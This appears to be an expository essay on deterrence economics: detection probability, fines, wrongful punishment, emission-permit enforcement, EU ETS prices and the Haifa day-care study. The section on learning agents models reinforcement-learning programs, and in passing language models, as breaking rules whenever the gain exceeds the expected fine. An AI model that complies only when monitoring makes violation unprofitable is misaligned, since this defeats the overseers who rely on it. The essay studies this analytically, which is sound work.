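# Imperfect monitoring and deterrence: how inspection rates and fines affect self-interested learning agents

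## When compliance pays: gain, detection probability and fine

Deterrence means preventing rule-breaking by threatening a penalty. Tax authorities, environmental agencies and ticket inspectors depend on it because they can't watch everyone all the time. Their monitoring is also imperfect in that they miss some violations and occasionally mistake a compliant act for a violation. A standard problem in the economics of law enforcement is how often such enforcers should inspect and how much they should fine. Analyses usually start with an agent that cares only about its own payoff and breaks the rule whenever doing so increases that payoff. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program that chooses its actions by the rewards they bring.

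Gaps in enforcement are normal. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes, 1998), a survey of research on environmental enforcement, cites an official US estimate that 65 per cent of regulated sources might be breaking air pollution limits. In the United Kingdom, the Environment Agency reported that between 48 and 83 per cent of trade dischargers kept to their numerical limits, depending on the region.

### The deterrence condition

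The agent's choice depends on three quantities. The gain, g, is how much more the agent gets from one violation than from complying. For a factory that leaves out a required filter, g is the money it saves on the filter. The detection probability, p, is the chance that the enforcer finds a given violation and fines the violator. The fine, F, is what a detected violator pays. Unless stated otherwise, the violator keeps the gain even when caught.

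Set the payoff from complying at zero. A violator collects g for certain and pays F with probability p, so a violation is worth g − pF on average. The agent therefore complies when

pF ≥ g, or equivalently F ≥ g/p.

The expected fine is pF. When the gain equals the expected fine, the agent has no reason to prefer either course, and we count that case as compliance.

The condition holds for a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average outcome. Such an agent is indifferent between a certain loss of 100 and a one-in-five chance of losing 500. A risk-averse agent dislikes the gamble itself, so a fine somewhat below g/p will deter it, while an agent that enjoys risk needs a fine above g/p.

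Heyes wrote the same condition from the firm's side. A firm complies if compliance costs no more than the expected penalty, and a violator's gain is the cost it avoids. Since these costs differ between firms, a single expected fine may lead some to comply and others to violate. Heyes pointed out that the firms that comply are always those that can do so most cheaply. If gains ranged evenly from 0 to 200 across an industry, an expected fine of 100 would make half the firms comply, and only an expected fine of 200 would make them all comply. Heyes thought full compliance was unachievable in most cases, because budgets and statutes limit how high an enforcer can raise pF.

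### From Beccaria to Becker

The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria described the parts of this condition in the eighteenth century, before it was expressed as algebra. In *Of Crimes and Punishments*, he argued that a punishment achieves its purpose when the harm it causes the offender exceeds the benefit he expected from the crime. Beccaria counted both the certainty of the punishment and the loss of the expected benefit towards that harm, and called any further severity superfluous and tyrannical. He also held that certainty prevents crime better than severity does. This is a separate claim about how people behave, because the detection probability p and the fine F enter the expected fine in the same way.

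The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham turned the idea into rules. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, his first rule is that the punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, and his seventh is that the punishment must be larger when it is less certain. In *The Rationale of Punishment*, he supposed a crime that yields £10 and an even chance of punishment. The offender then treats a £10 penalty like a certain loss of £5, so the legislator must raise the penalty to £20 to match the profit. This is F = g/p with g = 10 and p = 0.5.

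Bentham also corrected for delay and habit, which the formula leaves out. A late penalty loses force, so the legislator must increase it for delay as well as for uncertainty. For habitual offences such as coining, he wanted the penalty to cover the other offences that the person had probably committed unpunished. With a detection probability of 0.2, a habitual offender is punished for one offence in five on average, and a penalty that covers the gains from all five equals g/p. The correction for habit is then the same as the correction for uncertainty, so an enforcer that applied both would count the same undetected offences twice.

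Another of Bentham's rules concerns the size of a violation. He observed that if the penalty for stealing ten shillings is no greater than the penalty for stealing five, the theft of the second five goes unpunished. Heyes gave the modern form of this point. A firm that can choose how much to pollute keeps polluting until the cost it saves with one more unit equals the resulting rise in its expected fine. Once the firm has decided to violate, how far it goes depends on how steeply the fine rises with the violation, not on the fine's overall level. A flat fine of 500 may persuade some firms to stay within the limit, but it gives firms that exceed the limit no reason to stay close to it.

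The modern treatment dates from an article of 1968 by the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of that article, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders on this view have the same basic motives as everyone else and face different benefits and costs. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

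EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence, psychic income included, f is the money equivalent of the punishment, and U converts income into utility. For a risk-neutral person U is a straight line and the expression reduces to Y − pf. Comparing that with the income from lawful activity gives the deterrence condition again.

Becker added the cost of enforcement. Catching offenders takes police, courts and equipment, whereas a fine mostly transfers money from one party to another. His well-known argument for large, rare fines rests on this difference. He also asked how many offences a society should tolerate, which is a separate question from how to stop a given one. The condition pF ≥ g identifies the fine that makes an agent comply. An enforcer that wants to stop only violations whose harm exceeds their gain would instead set pF equal to the harm, and let agents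 with a larger gain commit the violation and pay the fine if caught. Heyes called this a Pigovian penalty, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing harmful activities at the value of the damage they do.

Some critics doubted that offenders calculate at all. Bentham replied that everyone calculates, some less exactly than others, and that the desire for money is the passion most given to calculation. Becker likewise denied that his approach required perfect knowledge or lightning-fast arithmetic. These replies are easier to accept for a firm weighing the price of a filter than for someone in a fight outside a bar, and economists mostly apply the condition to commercial enforcement problems.

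### How monitoring fails

Monitoring can fail when the enforcer doesn't inspect, inspects but misses the violation, or fines an agent that complied. These failures affect the agent's expected gain from violating rather than complying in different ways, and they call for different remedies.

Coverage is the share of situations that the enforcer inspects. A violation outside that share carries no risk, however good the inspectors are. Within it, an inspection finds an existing violation only with some probability, which depends on the instruments, the skill of the inspector and how visible the violation is. The detection probability is the product of the two:

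p = coverage × chance that an inspection finds the violation.

Coverage therefore sets an upper limit on p. If agents violate equally often at every site and do not know in advance which sites will be inspected, an agency that inspects a quarter of the sites cannot detect more than a quarter of the violations, even with flawless equipment.

Neither kind of undetected violation appears in the enforcer's own records. Heyes noted that when an agency reports that 70 per cent of firms comply, it has only failed to establish a violation at 70 per cent of them. He cited a 1979 American audit which found that only 3 per cent of the sources the Environmental Protection Agency had listed as compliant with air standards actually were. An agency that cuts back its inspections will therefore probably publish a higher compliance rate.

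Fining compliant agents weakens deterrence by reducing the reward for complying, because an agent that may be fined anyway gains less from following the rule. The risk of violating stays the same. In statistical terms, if innocence is the null hypothesis, punishing an innocent party is a type I error and acquitting a guilty one is a type II error.

### A worked example

Suppose a violation is worth 100 to the agent. The enforcer inspects 25 per cent of situations, and an inspection finds a violation 80 per cent of the time. The detection probability is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the fine must reach 100/0.2 = 500 to offset the gain. At that fine, an agent that violates five times can expect to gain 100 on four occasions and lose 400 on the other, after subtracting the gain from the fine, for a total of zero. At a fine of 450, it would gain 10 per violation on average.

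Better inspections can raise p only as far as the share of situations that inspectors check. If they found every violation in those situations, p would rise to 0.25 and the required fine would fall to 400. Doubling coverage without improving accuracy would raise p to 0.4 and cut the required fine to 250.

Now let the enforcer also fine compliant agents, with probability q = 0.05. Complying no longer yields zero. It costs qF on average, and the agent compares −qF with g − pF. It complies when

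F ≥ g/(p − q) = 100/0.15 ≈ 667.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, derived this condition in general form, with the two error probabilities in place of p and q. A mistaken fine and a missed violation weaken deterrence equally when agents are risk-neutral, a result they credited to Ivan Png (1986). In the example, the required fine would again be 667 if the enforcer fined no innocent agent but detected only 15 per cent of violations instead of 20.

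A higher fine cannot make up for monitoring that barely distinguishes violators from compliers. As q approaches p, the fine needed for compliance grows without limit, and when q equals p, no fine deters anyone, because violators and compliers are equally likely to be fined. Accepting weaker evidence can therefore weaken deterrence even when it catches more violators. Suppose it raises p from 0.2 to 0.24 and q from 0.05 to 0.12. The gap between them shrinks from 0.15 to 0.12, so the fine needed for compliance rises from 667 to 833.

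Return to an enforcer that makes no mistakes about compliant agents, and let detection take away the gain as well. The violator then keeps 100 only when it escapes, which happens with probability 0.8, and it complies when

F ≥ (1 − p)g/p = 80/0.2 = 400.

The fine is lower than 500 by the confiscated 100, so a detected violator loses the same amount either way. Confiscation alone does not deter unless detection is certain. Bentham wrote that nobody would commit a crime if the law always took away the gains, and that an additional penalty is necessary because offenders may escape. In the example, an enforcer that only confiscated would leave the violator with an average profit of 80. If the enforcer confiscated gains and also fined compliant agents at the 5 per cent rate, the required fine would be 80/0.15, or about 533.

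The figure of 667 applies when the enforcer makes mistakes about the act, treating compliant conduct as a violation, as can happen with a faulty emissions sensor. Rizzolli and Stanca report a 2006 objection by the economist Henrik Lando that mistakes about identity, where a violation has taken place but the enforcer blames the wrong party, do not weaken deterrence. If an agent runs the same risk of paying for somebody else's violation whether or not it commits one of its own, that risk reduces the payoffs from compliance and violation equally, and the required fine goes back to 500.

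Rizzolli and Stanca showed that for risk-averse agents a wrongful fine weakens deterrence more than a missed violation does, because an innocent agent has less wealth from which to pay the fine, having never received the gain. They ran two laboratory experiments in which participants could steal from one another under varying probabilities of both errors. Wrongful punishment did weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittal. The difference disappeared when they held the expected utility gain from stealing constant, so they found no sign of a special aversion to unjust punishment. This supports the ordinary expected-utility calculation, at least for small thefts in a laboratory where participants were told the probabilities.

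Wrongful fines also change the behaviour of agents that never intended to violate. With a fine of 667 and q = 0.05, every compliant agent that takes part in the activity loses about 33 on average. Heyes described how some polluting firms cut their emissions below the legal limit to lower the risk of a mistaken prosecution, while others may leave the sector. The condition for compliance does not include the cost of either response.

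All these calculations treat p as a fixed number that the enforcer can maintain. But an inspector who has to pay for each inspection may prefer not to inspect once everyone complies, in which case p also depends on the inspector's incentives.

### Another meaning of imperfect monitoring

Game theorists also use "imperfect monitoring" in a related sense, for repeated games in which players observe only a noisy signal of one another's actions. The classic case is a cartel. Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models firms that agree to restrict output but can observe only the market price. A low price may mean that a member has secretly produced more than its share, or that demand was weak. The firms sustain the agreement by starting a price war of fixed length whenever the price drops below a trigger level. In equilibrium no firm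 cheats, but price wars still occur because demand sometimes falls. The firms have to respond to low prices anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't.

That setting has no outside enforcer. The players monitor each other and punish by cooperating less later, which hurts the punishers too. Every firm sees the price in every period, so coverage is not the difficulty. The two settings share the problem of false alarms, in which parties who kept to the rule are punished. From here on, imperfect monitoring means the enforcement problem, in which an enforcer can impose fines but may miss violations or wrongly believe it has seen them.

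### Agents that know the odds and agents that learn them

The deterrence condition assumes that an agent knows p, or at least has a belief about it, and can multiply it by the fine. Many agents are not in that position. A driver rarely knows how many patrol cars are on the road, and a program that learns by trial and error receives only the consequences of its actions. Beccaria wrote that people govern their conduct by repeated impressions of evils they know. An agent of this kind is a learner. It is not told p and adjusts its behaviour to the rewards and fines it has received.

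If the fine in the earlier example rises to 600, above the required 500, a violation is worth 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −20, and an agent that knows the numbers complies from the start. A learner that tries a violation receives 100 with probability 0.8 and −500 with probability 0.2. It never observes −20, which is an average over many attempts, and the chance that its first five violations all go unpunished is about one in three.

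Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that deals with programs of this sort, and two of its methods recur in the study of deterrence. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the agent keeps a running estimate, Q, of how much each available action is worth. After taking an action it corrects the estimate for that action:

Q ← Q + α(reward − Q).

The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between what the agent received and what it expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the surprise added to the estimate. With α = 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0, an undetected violation worth 100 raises Q for violating to 10, and a second raises it to 19. If the enforcer catches the third violation, the reward is −500 and the estimate drops to 19 + 0.1 × (−519) = −32.9. Complying still has an estimate of 0, so the agent now prefers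 to comply.

Most of the time, a Q-learner picks the action with the highest estimate. It must also try the others occasionally, usually by choosing at random in a small share of cases, because an estimate changes only when the agent takes that action. The update above suits a choice with no lasting consequences. When an action affects the agent's next situation, the full method keeps a separate estimate for each action in each situation and adds the discounted value of the best next action to the reward.

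Policy-gradient training does not use such a table. The agent has a policy, a rule with adjustable parameters that assigns a probability to each action. It draws an action according to those probabilities, observes the reward and shifts the parameters slightly. A reward above some baseline, such as the recent average, makes the chosen action more likely, and a reward below the baseline makes it less likely. The shift is larger when the reward is further from the baseline, so one heavy fine can undo the effect of many small gains.

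The deterrence condition keeps a role for both kinds of learner, as a statement about averages. If a Q-learner continues to sample violations, its estimate for violating settles around g − pF, with fluctuations that are smaller the lower the learning rate. For a policy-gradient learner that violates with probability x, under the usual logistic form of the policy, the average shift in the parameter behind x is proportional to

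x(1 − x)(g − pF).

This is negative whenever pF exceeds g, so on average training reduces violations in the same cases where a calculating agent would comply at once. A single learner, however, sees only one random sequence of outcomes, which can mislead it for longer when fines are rarer. The factor x(1 − x) is also very small when x is close to 0 or 1, so an agent that nearly always violates will, on average, change slowly even when the expected fine exceeds the gain.

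## Setting a fine when the price of compliance is known

The smallest fine that deters a violation, g/p, depends on the agent's gain, which an enforcer usually can't see. A factory, for example, knows far better than any regulator what it saves by exceeding an emission limit. In his review *Notes on Enforcing Environmental Policies*, Chávez (2000) explains that regulators who try to match fines to gains need detailed information about each firm's operations. Much of that information is hidden, and a firm facing a fine has good reason to misstate it. A market can remove this problem when complying means holding something that firms buy and sell, because the price shows what a violator saved by not buying it.

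### What a permit price reveals

The standard case is the tradable emission permit. A regulator issues a fixed number of permits, which firms trade. At the end of the period, every firm must hold one permit for each unit it emitted. A firm that is one permit short has saved the market price of a permit, m.

Trading makes the gain from being a permit short the same for every firm, even though cutting emissions costs some of them much more than others. A firm that can cut a unit for less than the permit price m will do so, because it then has a permit to sell or one fewer to buy. Other firms will buy permits. Suppose permits cost 60 and a factory would have to spend 500 to remove its next unit of pollution. It still gains only 60 by being a permit short, because it would have complied by buying a permit.

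This also means that the regulator doesn't need to know each firm's costs. Chávez notes that under an ordinary emission limit, a regulator should check high-cost firms more often because they have more to gain from violating, but it would need to know firms' costs to identify them. In a competitive permit market, every firm gains m per missing permit, so the same detection probability and fine work for all of them. Stranlund (2006), in *The regulatory choice of noncompliance in emissions trading programs*, cites laboratory experiments he ran with James Murphy that confirmed that participants' violations did not depend on their abatement costs (the costs of cutting emissions).

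The permit price is not a reliable guide to a firm's gain from violating when the firm is large enough to move the price. Chávez and Stranlund (2003), in *Enforcing Transferable Permit Systems in the Presence of Market Power*, analysed a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. Suppose the dominant firm is buying 100 permits at 60, and buying one fewer would lower the price by 0.10. Leaving one permit unbought would save it 60 on that permit and about 10 on the rest, a gain of about 70. A dominant seller would gain less than 60 by keeping one permit fewer for itself, because selling the extra permit would lower the price of everything it sells. The enforcer should therefore check a dominant buyer more often than the other firms. To work out how much more often, it must know how strongly the price responds to the firm's purchases. That depends on the abatement costs of all the small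 firms, so the enforcer again needs the hidden cost data.

### A fixed fine and a moving price

Let f be the fine for each missing permit. A firm that is short saves m per unit and faces an expected fine of pf per unit, so it complies when

pf ≥ m.

Suppose the detection probability is 0.3 and the law fixes the fine at 100 for each missing permit. The expected fine is then 30, and firms comply as long as a permit costs no more than that. If the price rises to 60 while the fine and the detection probability stay the same, a firm gains 30 on average from every permit it fails to buy.

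Many schemes also make a detected violator buy the missing permits later. The violator then pays f + m when caught, and the condition becomes

p(f + m) ≥ m, or equivalently m ≤ pf/(1 − p).

With the same numbers, compliance holds up to a price of 30/0.7, or about 43. The make-up duty works like the confiscation of a gain. It still fails to deter violations at a price of 60, because the expected cost of a missing permit is only 0.3 × 160 = 48. The calculation assumes that the price will be the same when the violator has to make up the shortfall. The duty deters a firm less if it expects permits to become cheaper.

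The enforcer could instead set the fine as a multiple of the permit price, f = θm. The price then cancels from both sides of the condition, leaving pθ ≥ 1. With p = 0.3, the multiple must be at least 1/0.3, so a fine of 3.34 times the price is enough whether permits cost 30, 60 or 200, as long as violators can pay it. If violators must also buy the missing permits, a fine of 2.34 times the price is enough.

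American regulators have used or proposed penalties of this kind. According to Stranlund, the Environmental Protection Agency's Clear Skies proposal, which Congress never enacted, set the fine at three times the clearing price in the latest permit auction and deducted the missing permits from the violator's next allocation. A detected violator would have lost about four times the permit price for each missing permit, enough to deter violations if the probability of detection is at least 0.25. An existing programme for nitrogen oxides took three permits from a firm's next allocation for each one missing. A penalty paid in permits automatically rises and falls with the permit price.

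When the fine is a fixed multiple of the price, whether it deters violations depends only on p. If the enforcer believes that p is 0.3 but it is actually 0.2, a fine of 3.34 times the price gives an expected fine of only about two-thirds of the price, so violating is profitable at every price. A fixed fine of 100 would still deter violations up to a price of 20.

### How weak enforcement lowers the price

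So far, firms and the enforcer have taken the permit price as given. But firms that can violate instead of buying permits will not pay more for a permit than violating would cost them. In a scheme without a make-up duty, the expected fine therefore caps the permit price.

Suppose an industry would emit 100 units without regulation, and the regulator issues 50 permits. Firms make the cheapest cuts first, and the cost of the next cut rises evenly from 0 to 60 over the first 50 units. If everyone complied, emissions would fall to 50 and permits would trade at 60. But if the expected fine is 30 per unit, firms would rather violate than hold permits at any price above 30, so they sell, and the price drops to 30. They then make only the cuts that cost less than 30, which removes 25 of the 50 units needed. The industry emits 75 units, 25 of them without a permit.

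A third of emissions would be illegal even though the market price would exactly equal the expected fine, so an outsider who looked up the price might wrongly conclude that enforcement was just strong enough. The market price accurately measures the gain from one more violation, but it does not show how high the price would go if every firm complied. Full compliance in this industry requires an expected fine of at least 60, which the enforcer could reach by doubling f to 200.

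The feedback also matters when a price-tied fine uses an earlier price, as the Clear Skies formula would have done. The ceiling on the new price is then pθ times the old price. With p = 0.3 and a multiple of 3.34, the ceiling is 0.2 per cent above the old price, so a price held down at 30 would take hundreds of auctions to reach 60. With a multiple of 5, the ceiling would rise to 45 at the first auction and 67.5 at the second, when the price could reach 60. A multiple that barely satisfies the condition can keep a compliant market compliant, but it is poor at restoring compliance after violations have lowered the price.

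### Flat, rising and price-tied fines

Stranlund examined whether it is cheaper for a regulator to prevent every violation or tolerate a few while holding total emissions to a fixed target. The comparison counts the firms' abatement costs, the regulator's monitoring costs and the cost of collecting fines, which includes gathering evidence and going to court.

His model assumes risk-neutral firms that cannot influence the permit price and that always hold some permits. The regulator announces a detection probability and keeps to it. Audits measure emissions without error, and monitoring costs the same at every firm. The fine for the first missing permit exceeds the permit price, so full compliance is possible if the regulator monitors closely enough.

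Under a rising fine, each further missing permit costs the violator more than the one before. Stranlund wrote the fine for v missing permits as φv + γv²/2, so that the rate starts at φ and climbs by γ with each permit. A firm extends its violation until the expected fine for one more missing permit equals the permit price:

p(φ + γv) = m.

Monitoring less saves the regulator money, but violations grow and it has more fines to collect. If μ is the cost of monitoring one firm with certainty and β is the cost of collecting one unit of money in fines, full compliance is the cheapest outcome when βφ² ≥ γμ. Otherwise it is cheaper to tolerate some violations and issue correspondingly fewer permits, so that total emissions still meet the target.

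In this example, the permit price is 60, the fine rate starts at φ = 100 and rises by γ = 10 per missing permit, the monitoring cost μ is 500, and the collection cost β is 0.2. Some violation is worthwhile under the rising fine because βφ² (2,000) is less than γμ (5,000). The costs per firm are as follows.

| Fine | Detection probability | Missing permits | Monitoring | Collecting fines | Total |
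|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising, full compliance | 0.6 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Rising, cheapest level of violation | 0.3 | 10 | 150 | 90 | 240 |
| Flat rate of 150 | 0.4 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Flat rate of 200 | 0.3 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The flat rate of 200 is no higher than the rate a violator reaches under the rising fine after ten missing permits. It needs the same monitoring but deters violations from the first missing permit, so there are no fines to collect. Even a flat rate of 150 costs less than the best rising fine. Stranlund proved that whenever a rising fine makes some violation worthwhile, a flat fine no higher than the rate violators end up facing can achieve full compliance at a lower cost. He therefore recommended a flat fine that exceeds the expected permit price by as much as practicable, with enough monitoring to make every firm comply.

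At the minimum detection probability, m/f, a firm facing a flat fine is indifferent between buying a permit and going without. Stranlund's solution is to issue as many permits as the emission target allows, so that the market clears with no firm short of permits. A real regulator would want some margin above the minimum. The American sulphur dioxide programme had a large margin. Its fine was $2,000 per ton in 1990 dollars, while permits rarely cost more than $200, so a detection probability of about 0.1 would have been enough even without the programme's make-up duty. Compliance was nearly perfect. Stranlund contrasts the programme with a market for particulate emissions in Santiago, Chile, where enforcement was weak and violations were common. The comparison fits the theory, although the two schemes differed in many ways besides the fine.

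To choose p for a flat fine, the regulator must still forecast what permits will cost once emissions are at the target, which requires knowing the industry's abatement costs. With a price-tied fine, the regulator can set p = 1/θ without this forecast because the fine adjusts to the permit price. Jin, Zhang and Sheng (2014), in *The Regulatory Strategy in Emissions Trading System under Costly Enforcement*, extended Stranlund's model and simulated it with varied firms of limited rationality. They also found that full compliance was the best strategy and that a price-tied fine made it cheaper to achieve. Their simulation keeps much of Stranlund's structure, so it tests his assumption of perfectly calculating firms more than it provides independent evidence about real markets.

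One good reason to prefer a fixed fine is that it puts a ceiling on the permit price. If cutting emissions turns out to be far more expensive than anyone predicted, firms can pay the expected fine instead. Stranlund took the idea of this safety valve from work by the economist Juan-Pablo Montero. A price-tied fine sets no such ceiling, because it rises with the cost of complying. This is an advantage for a regulator that wants to meet a fixed target. But a regulator that weighs the harm from emissions against the cost of cutting them might prefer to let some firms pay the fine rather than comply, and Stranlund thought this might be the fundamental justification for a policy that allows violations.

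### The European Union's fine

The European Union's Emissions Trading System requires companies to surrender, by 30 September, one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies that fall short pay a fixed fine and must still surrender the missing allowances the following year. The Commission also publishes their names. Greenly, a carbon-accounting company, puts the fine at €100 per missing tonne before inflation adjustments, and about €118 in 2026.

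The allowance price peaked at over €92 in January 2026, according to Eurometal's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, and then fell as the Commission signalled that it would revise the system. KOBiZE's *Analiza rynku CO2* (2026), a Polish market report, recorded €68.93 on 27 February. In late June, Brannvoll's *EU-ETS market policy driven* reported a price of €78.50 for the December delivery contract.

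At a price of €78.50, a violator who is caught pays about €196.50 per tonne, counting the fine and the later purchase, so violating is unprofitable if the detection probability is at least 0.40. The required probability would be 0.37 at the February price and 0.44 at the January peak. Without the make-up duty, it would have ranged from 0.58 to 0.78, so the duty makes deterrence stronger and much less sensitive to the market price. But at the detection probability of 0.3 used earlier, the European fine would deter violations only at prices up to about €51.

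These probabilities matter for emissions a company conceals. A company that reports its emissions truthfully but surrenders too few allowances is fined automatically, so p is close to 1. It pays €118 per tonne and still owes the missing allowances, so complying is cheaper at any allowance price, unless the company expects the price to fall a lot by the following year. Because paying the fine for a reported shortfall does not cancel the debt, the fine does not cap the allowance price.

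A higher price would make concealment more tempting. RiEnergia reported a forecast by the consultancy ClearBlue Markets that the price would eventually reach €138.50 under the revision proposed in July 2026. If the fine were still €118, the required detection probability would be 0.54. Tying the fine to the price would keep this probability from rising with the price, and the EU already calculates a suitable index. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* describes how the Commission averages allowance auction prices to set the carbon charge on imports. S&P Global reported that this average was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026.

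### Prices and sanctions

All these calculations treat a fine as a price multiplied by a probability. In *Prices and Sanctions*, Cooter (1984) distinguishes a price, which someone pays to do something permitted, from a sanction, which someone suffers for doing something forbidden. A bridge toll is a price, whereas a speeding fine is a sanction because paying it doesn't give the driver the right to speed.

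The distinction matters even to people who care only about money. Costs rise smoothly with the activity under a price, but under a sanction, as the teaching site Living Economics explains in its summary of Cooter, they jump at the legal limit. A factory that would save 20 by emitting one more unit will emit more if the regulator lowers its charge from 20 per unit to 15. If the factory instead expects to lose 1,000 for any excess over a limit, the regulator could halve that sanction and the factory would stay at the limit, unless a large excess would save it more than 500. The regulator can therefore be fairly inaccurate about the size of a sanction, but it has to put the limit in the right place. Prices work better when the cost of complying varies widely, because those with the highest costs can pay instead.

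Under a permit scheme, firms pay a price for the emissions their permits cover and face a sanction for the rest. If the fine is proportional to the shortfall, the sanction is weak in Cooter's sense, because a firm that is one permit short owes the fine for only one permit. The total bill doesn't jump when a firm falls short, so firms' behaviour changes abruptly when the permit price passes the expected fine. The EU also publishes the names of companies that fall short, which adds a jump because a company is listed however small its shortfall.

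In *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, the philosopher Mark Migotti rejected the argument that penalties and prices are equivalent in practice because both attach costs to actions. The make-up duty illustrates the difference, because a company that pays the EU's fine has not acquired permission to emit. But for an agent that counts only its own payoff, the difference matters only if it changes what the agent expects to pay. Whether people respond differently to penalties and prices is an empirical question.

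### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any children whose parents were late. The contract did not specify any consequences for lateness. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for each child collected 10 or more minutes late. They cancelled the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The other four never had a fine.

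Late arrivals went up. The weekly averages per centre, calculated from the published counts, were:

| Weeks | Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, first weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first four weeks. The centres without a fine showed no trend, while the increase in the six centres that introduced a fine was statistically significant and persisted after they dropped it.

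It is unsurprising that a 10-shekel fine failed to stop lateness. Parents knew that the teachers would notice, so p was 1, and anyone who valued the extra time at more than 10 shekels had reason to pay. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. But lateness increased, which needs explaining because a small fine should at worst have had no effect.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations, one of which is based on information and is compatible with pure self-interest. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might have excluded their child. A parent who saw a 1 per cent chance of losing a place worth 5,000 shekels faced an expected cost of 50 shekels. Announcing a fine of 10 shekels suggested that the centre would do nothing worse, so the expected penalty fell. Parents still knew this after the fine was removed, which explains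 why lateness stayed high in the last four weeks.

The other explanation is a change in social norms. Parents had regarded the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, the researchers had to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They preferred neither explanation outright and said their data could not refute either. The information account needs fewer assumptions, and it leaves the deterrence condition intact as long as p and F cover every penalty the agent fears, including unwritten ones.

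The study's design limits how far the result extends. Only six centres introduced the fine, all in one part of one city. Living Economics objects that the details made the fine look like a price: the centres added it to the monthly bill, charged the same however late the parent was, and did not embarrass late parents in front of others. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, and noted that many American centres charged large fees that rose with the delay and appeared to have few late parents.

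Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) tried and failed to reproduce the effect in *Is a fine still a price*. They described a day-care setting to online participants and randomly assigned them to one of two fines or to a measure based on social norms. They then repeated the exercise with income tax reporting. In both cases, fines reduced the violations that participants said they would commit, and the reduction disappeared when the fine was removed. They found very little sign that fines displaced social motives. However, participants were answering questions about imagined situations and may not have accurately predicted how they would behave at the end of a working day.

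Israeli drivers also behaved as the ordinary theory predicts. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that they ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of being caught went up. Gneezy and Rustichini report that the fine for that offence was 1,000 shekels, a hundred times what a late parent paid, plus other penalties. Drivers also already knew that the law punished the offence, so a higher fine could not reassure them in the way the day-care notice may have reassured parents. Firms in a permit market are more like the drivers than the parents, since the law states their penalty in advance and they already treat permits as goods to buy and sell.

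## Large fines or frequent inspections

An enforcer can produce the same expected fine with many combinations of detection probability and fine. To deter a violation worth 100, it could detect one violation in five and charge 500, or detect one in a hundred and charge 10,000. The second policy needs far fewer inspections, but whether it works as well depends on how agents respond to risk, what they can pay, and what other effects a very large fine has.

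### The argument for the largest possible fine

Becker's argument starts from the point that catching offenders uses up resources, while a fine mostly transfers money. Risk-neutral agents respond only to the expected fine, pF. If the enforcer halves p and doubles F, these agents violate exactly as often as before, and enforcement costs less. The enforcer can then repeat the step. Becker concluded that with risk-neutral offenders, the loss to society is smallest when p is close to zero and F is high enough to keep pF at the desired level.

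The savings can be large. Suppose an enforcer oversees 10,000 sites, each inspection costs 50, and an inspection finds an existing violation 80 per cent of the time. A detection probability of 0.2 requires 2,500 inspections, which cost 125,000, while a probability of 0.01 requires only 125, which cost 6,250.

Becker set no upper limit on the fine. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, limited it to the violator's wealth, since nobody can pay more than they own. Whenever the fine is below that limit, the enforcer can raise it, inspect less and save money without changing anyone's behaviour. The best fine for risk-neutral agents therefore equals a violator's entire wealth. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledged that many scholars find this result unrealistic, and much of the later research is about which assumption produces it.

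Researchers can test whether agents respond only to the expected fine, pF, by changing p and F while holding their product constant. This equal-expected-fine comparison works as well on language models as on people in a laboratory. If agents respond only to pF, they will violate as often at p = 0.2 and F = 500 as at p = 0.01 and F = 10,000. A study that raises only F can't test this, because it raises the expected fine too.

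### Attitudes to risk

Economists often represent risk aversion with logarithmic utility, under which an extra unit of money matters less the more a person already has. Losing half of one's wealth is then about 69 times as bad as losing 1 per cent of it. Take an agent with this utility, wealth of 20,000 and a gain of 100 from violating. Under the two policies, violating is worth

0.8 × ln 20,100 + 0.2 × ln 19,600 ≈ ln 19,999

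0.99 × ln 20,100 + 0.01 × ln 10,100 ≈ ln 19,962.

Complying leaves the agent with 20,000. Violating is equivalent to having about 1 less than that under frequent inspection and about 38 less under rare inspection, although the expected fine is 100 in both cases. The rare, large fine therefore deters this agent more. With a fine of 10,000, an enforcer could reduce p to about 0.007 and still deter the violation.

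Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, showed that risk aversion can also reverse the case for large fines, although the effect above seems to strengthen it. For the agent above, a fine of 495 at p = 0.2 deters just as well as a fine of about 7,900 at p = 0.01. But some people will violate anyway, perhaps because they gain more. The public collects an average of 99 from each of their violations under the first policy and only 79 under the second. The violators are no better off under the second, because they bear more risk. A fine is then no longer a pure transfer, since part of the violator's loss benefits nobody. If people dislike risk enough, the burden of the added risk outweighs the savings on inspections, and the best fine is below the maximum.

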